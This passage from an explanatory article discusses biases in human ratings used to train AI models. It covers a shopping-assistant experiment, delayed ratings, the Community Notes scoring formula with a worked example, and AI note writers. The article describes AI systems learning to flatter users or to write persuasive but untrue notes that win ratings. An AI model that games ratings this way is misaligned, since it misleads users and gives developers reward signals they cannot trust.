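| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings were about the same for an assistant that helped them as for one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. A developer using those ratings to choose between the two would have picked the helpful one about half the time.

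Delaying the rating works well against confidence bias, because buyers can recognize a confident falsehood once the television arrives. It also weakens the reward for telling people what they hope to hear. But outcomes in the experiment were unusually easy to check, because each person had one requirement and the product either met it or didn't. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they wouldn't have rated an assistant lower for talking them out of a suitable product.

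For other kinds of question, a developer would have to wait for the real outcome or rely on a language model to simulate it. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes won't encourage the assistant to deceive, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said. But the simulated outcomes could still be wrong. A question about medieval trade may have no outcome to wait for or simulate. And if an assistant tells someone that they were right to quarrel with a friend, they may be just as pleased with the advice a month later, having never heard the friend's side.

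### Asking people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, deals with agreement bias by showing a note to everyone only if people who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. Contributors write these short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

Its scoring model, which *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced under the feature's original name, predicts each rating like this:

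predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

A helpful rating counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The constant μ is the general level of ratings, and i(rater) is how generous the rater is. The two f values place raters and notes on a line of viewpoints, so their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side. The remaining term, i(note), is the note's helpfulness apart from its viewpoint. X publishes notes with an i(note) of at least 0.40.

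The system has no direct data on what raters believe, so it infers their positions from their ratings by finding the values that best predict those ratings. It also penalises large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty as 0.15 for the i terms, which include a note's helpfulness, and 0.03 for the f terms, which represent viewpoint. Explaining a rating by viewpoint therefore incurs a smaller penalty than explaining it by helpfulness, and a note gets a high score only when viewpoint can't account for its support.

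Imagine two camps of equally generous raters, with 80% of the ratings coming from camp A:

| | Helpful ratings from camp A | Helpful ratings from camp B | Simple average | Average with both camps counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Note that both camps accept | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A simple average would favour the one-sided note because camp A is larger. The scoring model attributes the difference between the camps' ratings to viewpoint, so it favours the note that both camps accept. If μ were 0.2 and we ignored the penalties, the one-sided note would score 0.3 and the other 0.5, and X would publish only the note that scored 0.5.

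This approach needs a lot of ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty has about the same effect as adding nine ratings of zero to every note. A note that would eventually score 0.8 therefore needs about nine real ratings to reach the threshold, and one that would eventually score 0.6 needs about 18. But *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings.

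The model also accounts for only one line of disagreement, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains. A dispute that splits people in some other way can be mistaken for noise or unhelpfulness. More importantly for other distortions, the model doesn't correct for tastes that both camps share. If everyone prefers confident notes, those notes get a higher i(note). X has also given raters an incentive to guess what others will say. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) notes that people who rate a note as helpful may receive negative feedback if the system later classifies it as unhelpful.

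### Training on agreement across camps

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (June 2025), Li, De and colleagues proposed using these ratings to train models that write notes. A reward model would predict how various types of people would rate a draft, then combine the predictions into an expected i(note), which would serve as the reward. They didn't test this experimentally, and they warned that it could produce persuasive but untrue notes. They also expected that a model that only maximised this score would settle on a bland, inoffensive style.

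X opened Community Notes to AI writers that September. Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026, one of them was writing 52% of all the notes that X showed as helpful. It partly uses a version of the Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data. It drafts several notes, picks the one that another model predicts people will find most helpful, and later deletes notes that are doing badly. People still do all the rating. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a related system in which people can also suggest changes to an AI's draft, so the model gets feedback on what was wrong with it.

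The AI writer uses raters' time efficiently, producing those 52% of successful notes with 22% of the ratings. But Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, judge success by the same ratings that guide the writer, so we can't tell from their figures whether it has learned to write accurate notes or only notes that seem accurate. They cite a study that found 97% of the published notes it examined on Covid-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate, but that study predates AI writers.

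Training an assistant with a reward of this kind would strongly discourage flattery. An answer that takes the user's side in a political argument might please the user, but it would score poorly if the other side's likely reaction counted equally. The reward can also penalize accuracy when one side is wrong. If 90% of one camp and 30% of the other accept an accurate answer about vaccines, it averages 60% and scores lower than a vaguer answer that 65% of both camps accept. Developers would also need several people with different views to rate the same answer, or a model that reliably predicts their ratings. They can arrange this with paid raters, but only the user can give a thumbs-up to an answer in a private chat.
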